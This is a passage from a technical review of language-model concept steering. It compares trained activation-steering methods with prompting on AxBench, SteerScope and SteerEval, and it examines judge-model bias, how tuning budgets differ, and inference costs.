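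The percentages can mislead without the underlying scores. On the 9B model, the linear probe, which uses the weights of a simple concept detector as its steering vector, kept the largest share of its English gain in other languages, at 123%. But its overall gain was only 0.212 in English and 0.260 in other languages.

With 24 examples, the model-written prompt beat every trained method on both models. A-PSR trailed it by about 0.15 on each, so its advantage over prompting depends on having enough examples. A-PSR's results also varied with which examples were selected. On the 2B model, the standard deviation of a single concept's gain across the five selections averaged 0.119. The prompts don't use the examples, so the selection doesn't affect them.

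FLAS and LoRA lost the most on the 9B model. Yang and colleagues kept the steering factors they had chosen with the full training set, so some methods might recover part of the loss with new factors. HyperSteer did much better and came second to A-PSR among the trained methods on that model. It can learn from all 500 concepts at once, which may make up for having few examples of each. But FLAS also shares its network across concepts, so sharing can't be the whole explanation.

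### SteerEval's broad traits and exact requirements

SteerScope's concepts are still autoencoder labels. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) introduced SteerEval, a benchmark that doesn't rely on those labels. A language model proposed its concepts, and human annotators kept only those they all approved. The main results cover language features, sentiment and personality, with concepts at three levels of detail.

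The broadest level specifies what to express, such as positive sentiment. The middle level adds how to express it, for example through images of natural growth and the seasons. The narrowest level is an exact requirement that a program could check, such as including the botanical term "vernalization". These examples come from the template Xu and colleagues used to generate the concepts.

SteerScope compares RePS, prompts and two untrained methods on three models. SteerEval also takes the harmonic mean of ratings for concept, instruction and fluency, but its scale runs from 0 to 4. The scores below are averages over the three subject areas, with 24 concepts at each level.

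| Model and method | What to express | How to express it | Exact requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B, prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B, RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt with three examples | 3.08 | 3.36 | 3.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RePS | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt | 2.85 | 3.12 | 2.72 |
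| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt with three examples | 3.33 | 3.50 | 3.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RePS | 2.87 | 2.78 | 1.00 |

At the broadest level, RePS scores higher than the plain prompt on all three models, but by at most 0.06, which is too small a difference to separate them with so few concepts. RePS learns from example answers, so the prompt with three examples is arguably the fairer comparison. That prompt clearly beats RePS on Qwen and Llama and ties with it on Gemma.

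At the middle level, RePS beats the plain prompt on personality on all three models (3.48 to 3.21 on Gemma, for instance), but loses on sentiment and language features.

RePS falls far behind on exact requirements. On Llama, the best steering factor found for 14 of the 24 requirements was 1, the lowest selected anywhere. Stronger steering apparently did more harm than good for those requirements. A fixed vector can push an answer towards botany, but it is poorly suited to making the model use one rare word. A-PSR had a similar problem with formatting rules that specify a number or a phrase.

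The appendix adds a fourth subject, reasoning patterns, such as deducing conclusions strictly from stated premises. The plain prompt beats RePS here even at the broadest level, by 3.08 to 2.69 on Gemma, 3.26 to 1.84 on Qwen and 3.43 to 2.19 on Llama.

Xu and colleagues suggest that prompting leads on AxBench partly because many of the benchmark's autoencoder labels are quite specific. The Gemma-2-9B results fit this idea, because RePS trails the prompt by 0.183 on AxBench's labels but matches it on SteerEval's broad traits. RePS is the only recent trained method in their comparison, so it is unknown whether A-PSR would beat the prompt on broad traits or do better than RePS on exact requirements.

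## How far the scores depend on the judge model

Nearly every AxBench score so far is based on ratings from one small model, GPT-4o-mini. In the standard setup, the same model also writes the steering prompts and the training answers. Each of these roles could bias the comparison towards either prompting or the trained methods, and several comparisons are close enough that a small bias could change which one scores higher.

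### GPT-4o-mini's three roles

GPT-4o-mini both writes the steering prompts and judges the answers, which could raise prompting's scores. When it writes a prompt, it expands a short label into its own idea of the concept. The AxBench paper by Wu and colleagues prints the prompt it wrote for "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", which suggests mentioning the joy of a sunny day or how teamwork can lead to fulfilling outcomes. GPT-4o-mini probably looks for similar things when it later checks an answer for the concept.

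GPT-4o-mini could favor the trained methods as a judge because it also wrote the answers they learn to imitate, and a model may well rate text in its own style more highly. Prompting could benefit because the template for steering prompts doesn't discourage words from the concept's label, as the template for training answers does. A prompted answer can therefore name the concept outright, which makes the concept easier to spot.

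SteerScope is a partial check on both biases, because DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote its prompts and training answers and GPT-4o-mini was only the judge. A-PSR still beat the prompt on both Gemma-2 models, so its lead doesn't depend on the judge having written its training data.

GPT-4o-mini rates each answer in three separate requests. The fluency request contains only the answer, the instruction request contains the answer and what the user asked, and the concept request contains the answer and the concept label. AxBench reports that with a single combined rating, the model usually ignored a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction.

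The judge runs at a temperature of 1, so its output is partly random and it may rate the same answer differently a second time. That noise mostly averages out over thousands of answers, but a consistent preference would not. The RePS experiments gave weak evidence of a preference for longer answers, which would help FLAS, whose answers could be twice as long as those from prompting.

### Choosing the steering factor by the judge's rating

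AxBench chooses the steering factor, which sets the steering strength, on one set of instructions and scores it on another. This keeps a factor's lucky results on the first set out of its final score. But the same judge rates both sets, so a bias in the judge can affect both the choice of factor and the final score. If GPT-4o-mini gave full concept marks to answers that just repeat a few words about bridges, for example, AxBench would tend to choose factors that cause such repetition and then give them high final scores. Prompting has no steering factor, so it isn't tuned to the judge in this way.

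Training settings can also be fitted to the judge. The AxBench team chose ReFT-r1's settings by how well it detected concepts in text, without using the judge's steering scores. In the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues chose settings by steering score, so part of RePS's gain over ReFT-r1 may come from a better fit to GPT-4o-mini. FLAS uses one flow time for every concept and PrOSV learns its factor in training, which leaves less room for fitting at test time. Choosing factors with one judge and scoring the answers with another would show how much this fitting affects the scores.

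### How well the judge recognises a concept

AxBench's concept detection task also serves as a test of the judge. GPT-4o-mini rated labelled texts for the presence of a concept on its usual scale of 0 to 2. It rated a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it about 93% of the time, counting ties as half. Some of the texts without the concept were made deliberately difficult by using a related word in a different sense.

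That is a good result, but a simple classifier that only counts words reached 91%. GPT-4o-mini also had an advantage because it wrote the texts that contain the concept. Steered answers from Gemma can be much stranger, so GPT-4o-mini may judge them less accurately.

One of the paper's sample ratings looks plainly wrong. A strongly steered model was told to explain natural selection but rambled about picnics, laughter and sunshine. The paper gives this answer 0 for the concept and 2 for the instruction, when the reverse would make more sense. The previous sample has the same ratings, so this may be a copying error in the paper rather than the judge's mistake.

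### Checks against human ratings

In AxBench's small human check, five people reportedly scored 30 answers each, and the correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the humans and 0.57 among the humans. On those figures, the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. Jafari and colleagues also compared judge scores with human ratings for MetaSteer, reportedly on 50 answers.

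Xenos and colleagues ran a more detailed study for CCS. They had 23 people rate 296 answers, covering 10 concepts and 60 instructions, without knowing which method had produced each answer. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B with AxBench's instructions. The people and the judge ranked the five methods in the same order, and both gave CCS an overall score of 1.01. They agreed less about individual answers:

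| | Fluency | Instruction | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical ratings from different people | 71% | 67% | 55% |
| Correlation between people and judge | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The correlation for fluency is low partly because people and the judge applied different standards. People gave 77% of the answers the top mark, while the judge gave 59% of them a 1. When most human ratings are the same, the judge's ratings have little variation to match.

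Xenos and colleagues also had to clarify the concept scale for their human raters. AxBench reserves a 2 for "stronger and more natural integration", and they found that people would otherwise mark an answer down because the concept had nothing to do with the question. Concept steering is supposed to produce such answers, so they told raters to consider only how well the concept fitted into the sentences. AxBench's judge doesn't get this clarification, and it may penalise whichever method forces the concept in more bluntly.

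None of these studies settles the close comparison between a prompt and the best activation methods. AxBench checked its judge, but no steering vector in that paper came near the prompt on the 9B model. MetaSteer changes the model's weights instead of steering its activations, and the CCS study included neither a prompt nor any method trained with gradients.

A human study of that comparison would need to be fairly large. Suppose the overall scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 0.7, which is plausible on this scale. The study would need about 860 instructions, each answered by both methods, to distinguish A-PSR's lead of 0.066 over the re-run prompt on the 9B model from chance. It would need only about 160 for A-PSR's lead of 0.152 in SteerScope.

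### How a stricter judge can reverse a ranking

The difference between a concept rating of 0 and 1 matters most, because the harmonic mean makes the overall score 0 if any single rating is 0. The AxBench paper's samples on natural selection, where the concept was again positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences, show how much can depend on that difference.

The prompted model's answer clearly explained how birds' beaks evolve, described nature's tinkering as fascinating and compared it to an artist at work. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 1 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, which gives a harmonic mean of 1.5. The ReFT-r1-steered model's answer described a meadow of colourful birds that bring joy to onlookers, and included little about selection. Its ratings were 1, 1 and 2, which give a harmonic mean of 1.2.

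A stricter judge could reasonably find no enjoyable experience in the prompted answer and rate the concept 0. The prompt's score would then drop from 1.5 to 0, and ReFT-r1 would win. If the score were an ordinary mean, the same change would only have produced a tie at 1.33.

The same thing can happen to averages. Suppose a prompt brings out the concept fully in five of ten answers and not at all in the rest, while a steered model shows it only faintly in eight of ten. If every answer is otherwise perfect, the prompt averages 1.0 and the steered model averages 1.2. If the judge model counts the concept as absent from two of those eight answers, the steered model's average falls to 0.9.

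Many of the published leads could disappear just as easily. Fluency ratings on the 9B model average only a little above 1, so a typical answer that faintly hints at the concept might get ratings of 1, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.2. The last column below shows what share of a method's answers would have to fall from 1.2 to 0 to erase its lead over the prompt, if the prompt's scores stayed the same.

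| Method and test | Lead over the prompt | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, 9B, held-in | 0.016 | 1.3% |
| FLAS, 9B, held-out | 0.022 | 1.8% |
| PrOSV, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.042 | 3.5% |
| A-PSR, 9B, against the re-run prompt | 0.066 | 5.5% |
| A-PSR, 9B, in SteerScope | 0.152 | 13% |
| FLAS, 2B, held-out | 0.253 | 21% |

In practice, a stricter judge would lower the prompt's score too, so the ranking changes only if one side has more borderline answers.

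A different judge could also widen a lead. If it rated fluency as highly as the people in the CCS study did, an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 for concept, instruction and fluency would gain 0.5, one rated 1, 2 and 1 would gain 0.3, and one without the concept would gain nothing. That would probably help A-PSR, which expresses the concept more strongly than the prompt does.

### Scoring the same answers with a second judge

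None of the comparisons above uses a second judge to rescore the same AxBench answers from a prompt and a leading activation method. Jafari and colleagues come closest. They had several language models judge selected answers from their own tests of MetaSteer and report strong agreement, but MetaSteer isn't activation steering.

Some teams, such as Arad and colleagues with their autoencoder features, used a different judge from the start. They also changed other things, so it is unknown how much of any difference in scores comes from the judge.

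Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, properly checked how far their scores depended on the judge model, though for a different steering problem. They steered answers to climate questions towards one of four values, such as social justice, and measured whether emphasis on the other three rose too. For each question, the judge saw a steered and an unsteered answer and picked the one that emphasised a given value more. The score was the steered answer's win rate on the intended value minus its average win rate on the others.

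With DeepSeek-Chat as the judge, correcting for overlap between the steering vectors raised this score from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the methods again, the two judges' scores for the corrected method were almost the same, at 15.25 and 15.42 points. The correction also raised the score with a third judge, GPT-5-mini. But the judges agreed only moderately on individual comparisons, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.393, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

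Average scores can evidently stay similar across judges even when the judges often disagree about single answers. This offers some reassurance about the large gaps on AxBench, but less about the small ones. In the same study, prompting scored 16.9 points and the corrected method scored 14.0, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Pan and colleagues compared answers side by side because separate ratings were too coarse to detect subtle changes in emphasis. AxBench rates each answer separately. Where prompting and steering score almost the same, the result might be clearer if the judge saw both answers to the same instruction, in random order.

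### Scoring concepts by rule

A program can replace the judge when the concept is an exact rule. In the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues wrote programs to score the 20 formatting and style rules in their suppression tests, though language models still rated relevance and fluency.

When the user made no attempt to override the ban, RePS beat the better of two prompts on the 12B model (1.104 to 0.815) and the 27B model (0.960 to 0.815), but lost to it on the 9B model (1.124 to 1.220). On ordinary AxBench concepts, with GPT-4o-mini rating the concept, the prompt had won at suppression on every model. The reversal on the larger models could equally come from the scoring or from the change to formatting rules.

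A-PSR's results raise the same question, because on Gemma-2-9B it beat the prompt on AxBench but not on formatting rules that a program checked.

Rules can't cover most of AxBench's concepts. A program can look for digits when the concept is numerical references, but it would be hard to write one that detects "statements about the nature and condition of entities". The word-counting classifier could provide a second check on the concept rating with little compute, but it was trained on GPT-4o-mini's texts, so it might be biased towards methods trained on the same texts.

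### Prompt scores copied from January 2025

Several papers compare a new method with a prompt score from an earlier paper. The RePS paper's four prompt scores on the 2B and 9B Gemma models match the original AxBench scores to three decimal places, and the HyperSteer and PrOSV papers repeat some of the same numbers. New runs would be very unlikely to produce exactly the same scores, because both Gemma's answers and the judge's ratings involve random sampling. FLAS's prompt scores come from the HyperSteer paper.

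The prompt and the new method went through different rounds of judging, possibly with slightly different versions of GPT-4o-mini. AxBench requested the model by its general name, which OpenAI can redirect to a newer version.

Copying the original prompt score instead of rerunning the prompt seems to make little difference on Gemma-2-9B. The original score was 1.075. Heyman and Vandeputte got 1.054 when they reran the prompt, and Bao and colleagues got 1.079 on 100 concepts. Xenos and colleagues got 1.03 with a different judge, 50 concepts and a one-line prompt.

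Differences of this size don't change the conclusion that the prompt beats RePS and PrOSV on that model. But the 0.021 difference between the original score and Heyman and Vandeputte's re-run is about as large as FLAS's lead there, and larger than HyperSteer's. On Gemma-2-9B, A-PSR is the only activation steering method in these comparisons that beat a prompt tested in the same experiment.

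## Data and tuning on each side, and how strong the prompt baseline is

When a trained steering method beats a prompt, part of its lead may come from having more data and tuning. AxBench provides 72 example answers per concept for training and tries 14 strengths for most steering methods. The prompt is a single, unrevised draft by GPT-4o-mini.

### What each method needs

The table below shows what it takes to add one new concept on Gemma-2-2B. The judged answers are those AxBench uses only to choose a steering factor.

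| Method | Example answers | Judged answers | Parameters trained for the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LoRA | 72 | 0 in AxBench, 70 in the RePS paper | about 70,000 |
| RePS vector | 72 pairs | 70 | about 2,300 |
| PrOSV | 72 pairs | 0 | about 2,300 |
| A-PSR | 72, plus a steering prompt | 70 | about 120,000 |
| HyperSteer | 0 | up to 70 | 0 |
| FLAS | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To train a RePS vector for a concept such as biochemical compounds, GPT-4o-mini writes 72 answers that include the concept and 72 plain answers to the same instructions. Training takes five to eight minutes, according to Wu and colleagues. To choose the steering factor, the steered model answers five instructions at each of 14 factors, and GPT-4o-mini rates each of the 70 answers three times, which takes 210 requests.

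In the AxBench paper, one training example cost less than $0.00006, so 144 of them cost under a cent. Wu and colleagues paid $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-4o-mini. If each rating uses about 400 input tokens and 100 output tokens, the 210 requests needed to choose the factor cost roughly 2.5 cents, which is more than the training data.

Other work has to happen only once per model. A dash marks methods without a comparable count of settings.

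| Method | Examples of other concepts | Training settings tried | Shared parameters | Extra work at inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 93 more prompt tokens |
| LoRA | 0 | up to 40 in AxBench, 72 in the RePS paper | 0 | none once merged into the weights |
| RePS vector | 0 | 72 | 0 | one vector addition per token |
| PrOSV | 0 | up to 192 | 0 | four vector additions per request |
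| A-PSR | 0 | – | 0 | a dot product and a vector addition per token in every layer |
| HyperSteer | about 1.1 million | – | 2.6 billion | processing the prompt takes over three times as long |
| FLAS | about 1.1 million | – | 98 million | each new token takes 52% longer |

HyperSteer and FLAS need no new examples because they learn from Concept16k in advance. For the 9B model, that set has 1,152,216 examples. Each of the 16,000 concepts has 72, and the remaining 216 are probably answers without any concept, which all the concepts share. At AxBench's price per example, the whole set would cost less than $70.

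FLAS's 1.15 million training examples are excessive for a single concept, since a RePS vector needs only 72. But separate RePS vectors for 16,000 concepts would need just as many examples as FLAS, and they still couldn't handle a new concept. FLAS can also beat the prompt with less data. On the 2B model, it did so somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts, or about 137,000 to 396,000 examples.

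Simple methods may not need all their examples either. AxBench trained ReFT-r1 on 6 to 144 examples per concept for ten concepts, and its steering scores levelled off as the number of examples grew. Stronger methods seem to benefit more from extra data, since A-PSR beat the prompt in SteerScope with the full training set but not with 24 examples.

The trained methods also benefit from a search over training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. For each combination of method and loss, Wu and colleagues tried 72 settings on the Gemma-2 models and 168 on the Gemma-3 models, about 1,000 runs in all. The search grid that Bao and colleagues list for PrOSV has 192 combinations for each Gemma-2 model. Both teams compared settings on the same three concepts: online gambling, biochemical compounds, and names and places linked to legal cases. All three are among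 the 500 concepts on the 9B test list, but they are too few to change the average much.

### One draft per concept

In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini writes the steering prompt for each concept, which makes the prompt baseline more elaborate than a fixed sentence with the concept filled in. Wu and colleagues use a template to give GPT-4o-mini the concept's label and instruct it to write a prompt that will make a model include content related to the concept, "even if it doesn't directly answer the question or seems out of context". GPT-4o-mini may add examples of its own to the prompt.

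GPT-4o-mini writes this prompt without seeing the 72 training answers, the instructions Gemma will have to answer, or Gemma's responses to any earlier draft. It runs at a temperature of 1, so a second request would produce a different prompt. AxBench uses the first prompt instead of choosing among several, and has no way to make a prompt stronger or weaker.

The drafts vary in style. The one for enjoyable experiences is a paragraph, while one that Bao and colleagues quote for programming constructs and data structures is a single sentence. Bao and colleagues' prompts average 93 tokens.

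Bao and colleagues re-ran the prompt baseline on Gemma-2-9B and got a score of 1.079, against 1.075 originally. The standard deviation across their 100 concepts was 0.23, which gives a standard error of 0.023, so the difference of 0.004 is well within one standard error.

This is good evidence that the original baseline score didn't depend on a lucky set of prompts, but it doesn't show whether the prompts are good. Two large batches of first-draft prompts from the same writer will get about the same average score, even if revision would improve most of them.

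### What a well-tuned prompt would be

One way to tune the prompt would be to give it the same selection procedure that steering vectors get:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes 14 prompts for the concept, from a gentle hint to a blunt order.
2. Gemma answers the five selection instructions with each prompt, which makes 70 answers.
3. The judge rates the answers, and the prompt with the highest mean score wins.
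4. AxBench scores that prompt on the other five instructions.

This takes exactly as many answers and judge requests as choosing a steering factor. For 500 concepts, the judge would cost about $13.

The gain would depend on how much the 14 prompts differ in quality. Suppose that the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 0.7, so a mean of five answers has random noise of about 0.31. If the prompts' true average scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, choosing the apparent best of 14 would gain about 0.05 on average. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it would gain about 0.18. (Both figures assume normal distributions.)

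On the 9B model, the smaller of those gains would erase FLAS's held-out lead of 0.022 and most of A-PSR's lead of 0.066. FLAS would probably still be ahead on the 2B model, where its lead is 0.253.

Nobody has measured how much AxBench's draft prompts differ for the same concept, but other results suggest that a prompt's details can matter a lot. In SteerScope, the model-written prompt scored 0.24 higher than the one-line prompt on the 2B model. When Wu and colleagues used prompts to ban certain formats and styles, moving the prompt from before to after the user's request raised the score from 0.924 to 1.220 on the 9B model and from 0.843 to 1.034 on the 2B model.

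Those prompts kept something out of the answer, so the result may not hold for prompts that add a concept. But AxBench always puts the steering prompt first, and putting it last would be easy to test. The best position also depends on the use. When users told the 12B model to ignore its other instructions, the prompt scored 0.427 at the start and 0.171 at the end.

A tuned prompt could also include some of the answers that LoRA and RePS train on. An average AxBench example has about 17 tokens of instruction and 102 of answer, so all 72 examples would take roughly 8,600 tokens, slightly more than Gemma-2's context window of 8,192. Three examples would take only about 360 tokens, and adding three helped prompts on most of SteerEval's tests.

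Automatic prompt optimisation applies these ideas through a search. A language model generates several prompts, and a program scores them on a small set of instructions. The program then gives the model the scores and some of the failures, and the model writes new prompts meant to fix them. After a few rounds, the program keeps the best prompt. For AxBench, the search could use the five selection instructions and the usual judge, and leave the other five instructions for the final score. It could stay within 70 judged answers by testing seven prompts in the first round and seven revised ones in the second.

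Software for tuning prompts already exists. DSPy is a library for building and tuning programs that call language models, and MIPRO is a method that searches for good instructions and examples to put in a prompt. Wu and colleagues used both while developing RePS, but to write new training examples rather than to improve the steering prompt.

None of the comparisons above optimises the steering prompt on AxBench's concepts. The published prompt scores are therefore those of decent first drafts, and it is unknown how much higher a tuned prompt would score.

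An optimised prompt could exploit quirks in GPT-4o-mini's judging, for example by telling Gemma to repeat the concept's label word for word, so a second judge should rate the final answers. With only five instructions, a long search could also find a prompt that works on those five and not on others. A prompt that takes 70 judged answers to write would also lack the simplicity that made AxBench's result striking.

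The fairest prompt baseline also depends on the method. A-PSR gets 72 examples and a choice of strengths for each concept, so it should be compared with a prompt developed with the same help. FLAS uses only a new concept's label and one fixed strength, so an unrevised prompt draft is a reasonable baseline for each concept. Even then, someone could use a few hundred of FLAS's training concepts to improve the template that produces all the drafts. Like training FLAS, this would only need to be done once, and it would take much less work.

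### Were the LoRA baselines well tuned?

LoRA trailed the prompt in every column of the original results, but AxBench tested only a small version of it, which changed one weight matrix, the output matrix of the attention block, in each of four layers. AxBench also didn't tune LoRA's strength, while for ReFT-r1 it chose the best of 14 strength factors for each concept.

The RePS paper removed that last disadvantage by training LoRA at varying strengths and then selecting from 14 strengths after training. With the ordinary language-modelling loss, LoRA's scores on the 2B model rose from about 0.64 to 0.710 and 0.723. On the 9B model they fell slightly, to 0.578 and 0.549.

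For the same method on the 9B model, AxBench tried learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.005, whereas the RePS paper tried only 0.04 and 0.08. Both searches led to similar scores, so a badly chosen range in one of them can't be the whole explanation. But neither search covered the range between 0.005 and 0.04, and the best rate could be there.

The choice of tuning concepts may have put LoRA at a further disadvantage. Wu and colleagues wanted three representative concepts, so they trained RePS vectors on ten and kept the three whose scores best followed the average across steering factors. Those three may not be representative for LoRA.

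Full fine-tuning, which trains all of a model's weights, gives some idea of whether training more weights would help. AxBench tested it on 20 concepts from each of the 2B model's two lists, where it scored 0.637 and 0.714. That is no better than LoRA on one list and 0.073 better on the other. Training more weights therefore didn't help much, at least with 72 examples and the ordinary loss.

Later results on the 2B model show that the original LoRA scores were too low. RePS training raised them to about 0.8, and the rank-8 LoRA in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* reached 0.914. It is still unclear whether LoRA's scores on the 9B model are also too low. LoRA closed only 25% of the gap on that model in SteerScope, and none of these papers reports a broad search over rank, layers, weight matrices and learning rate together. Until someone runs one, we can only say that a steering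 method beats or matches a lightly tuned LoRA on the 9B model.

### What a steering prompt costs at inference

Prompting needs no training, but the model has to process the steering prompt with every request. A steering vector avoids this extra processing. Bao and colleagues give an example with Llama-2-7B, an older open model, in which a 100-token steering prompt comes before a 20-token instruction and the answer is 128 tokens long.

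With the steering prompt, the model has to process 120 tokens instead of 20 before it starts to answer. This stage takes about six times as much computation, and the steering prompt accounts for 84% of it. Each new token then takes 0.41% more computation because it has to attend to 100 more tokens. By the same formulas, the whole request takes about 68% more computation.

A steering vector adds about 0.00003%. PrOSV adds even less, because it edits 4 tokens instead of all 148.

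This example is close to the worst case for prompting because the request is so short. With a user prompt of 16,000 tokens, the steering prompt adds less than 1% to the initial processing. A server can also compute the steering prompt's keys and values once for each concept and reuse them across requests, because the steering prompt comes first and later tokens can't affect it. Reusing them leaves little more than the 0.41%.

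Caching a processed prompt for reuse takes memory. For Llama-2-7B at the usual 16-bit precision, the keys and values of a 100-token prompt take up about 52 megabytes, while a steering vector takes up 8 kilobytes. The difference might matter to someone who wants thousands of concepts ready at once, though they could also store the prompts as text and process them when needed.

The steering prompt also uses some of the model's context, the text it can read at once. Its 93 tokens take about 1% of Gemma-2's limit. If tuning added three examples, the prompt would be nearly five times as long.

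The trained method FLAS slows down each new token far more than a steering prompt does. LoRA adds no delay if its changes are merged into the model's weights, but Wu and colleagues note that merging is impractical when one server has to handle many different LoRAs.

RePS and PrOSV take the least computation to run, but on the 9B model they score well below the prompt. A-PSR offers a better combination of score and computation. It needs one dot product and one scaled vector addition per token in each layer, which by Bao and colleagues' formulas adds about 0.005% to the computation on the 9B model. For someone who sends many short requests about the same few concepts, the computation saved over prompting could make up for that used to train A-PSR, even if a tuned prompt scored just as well.
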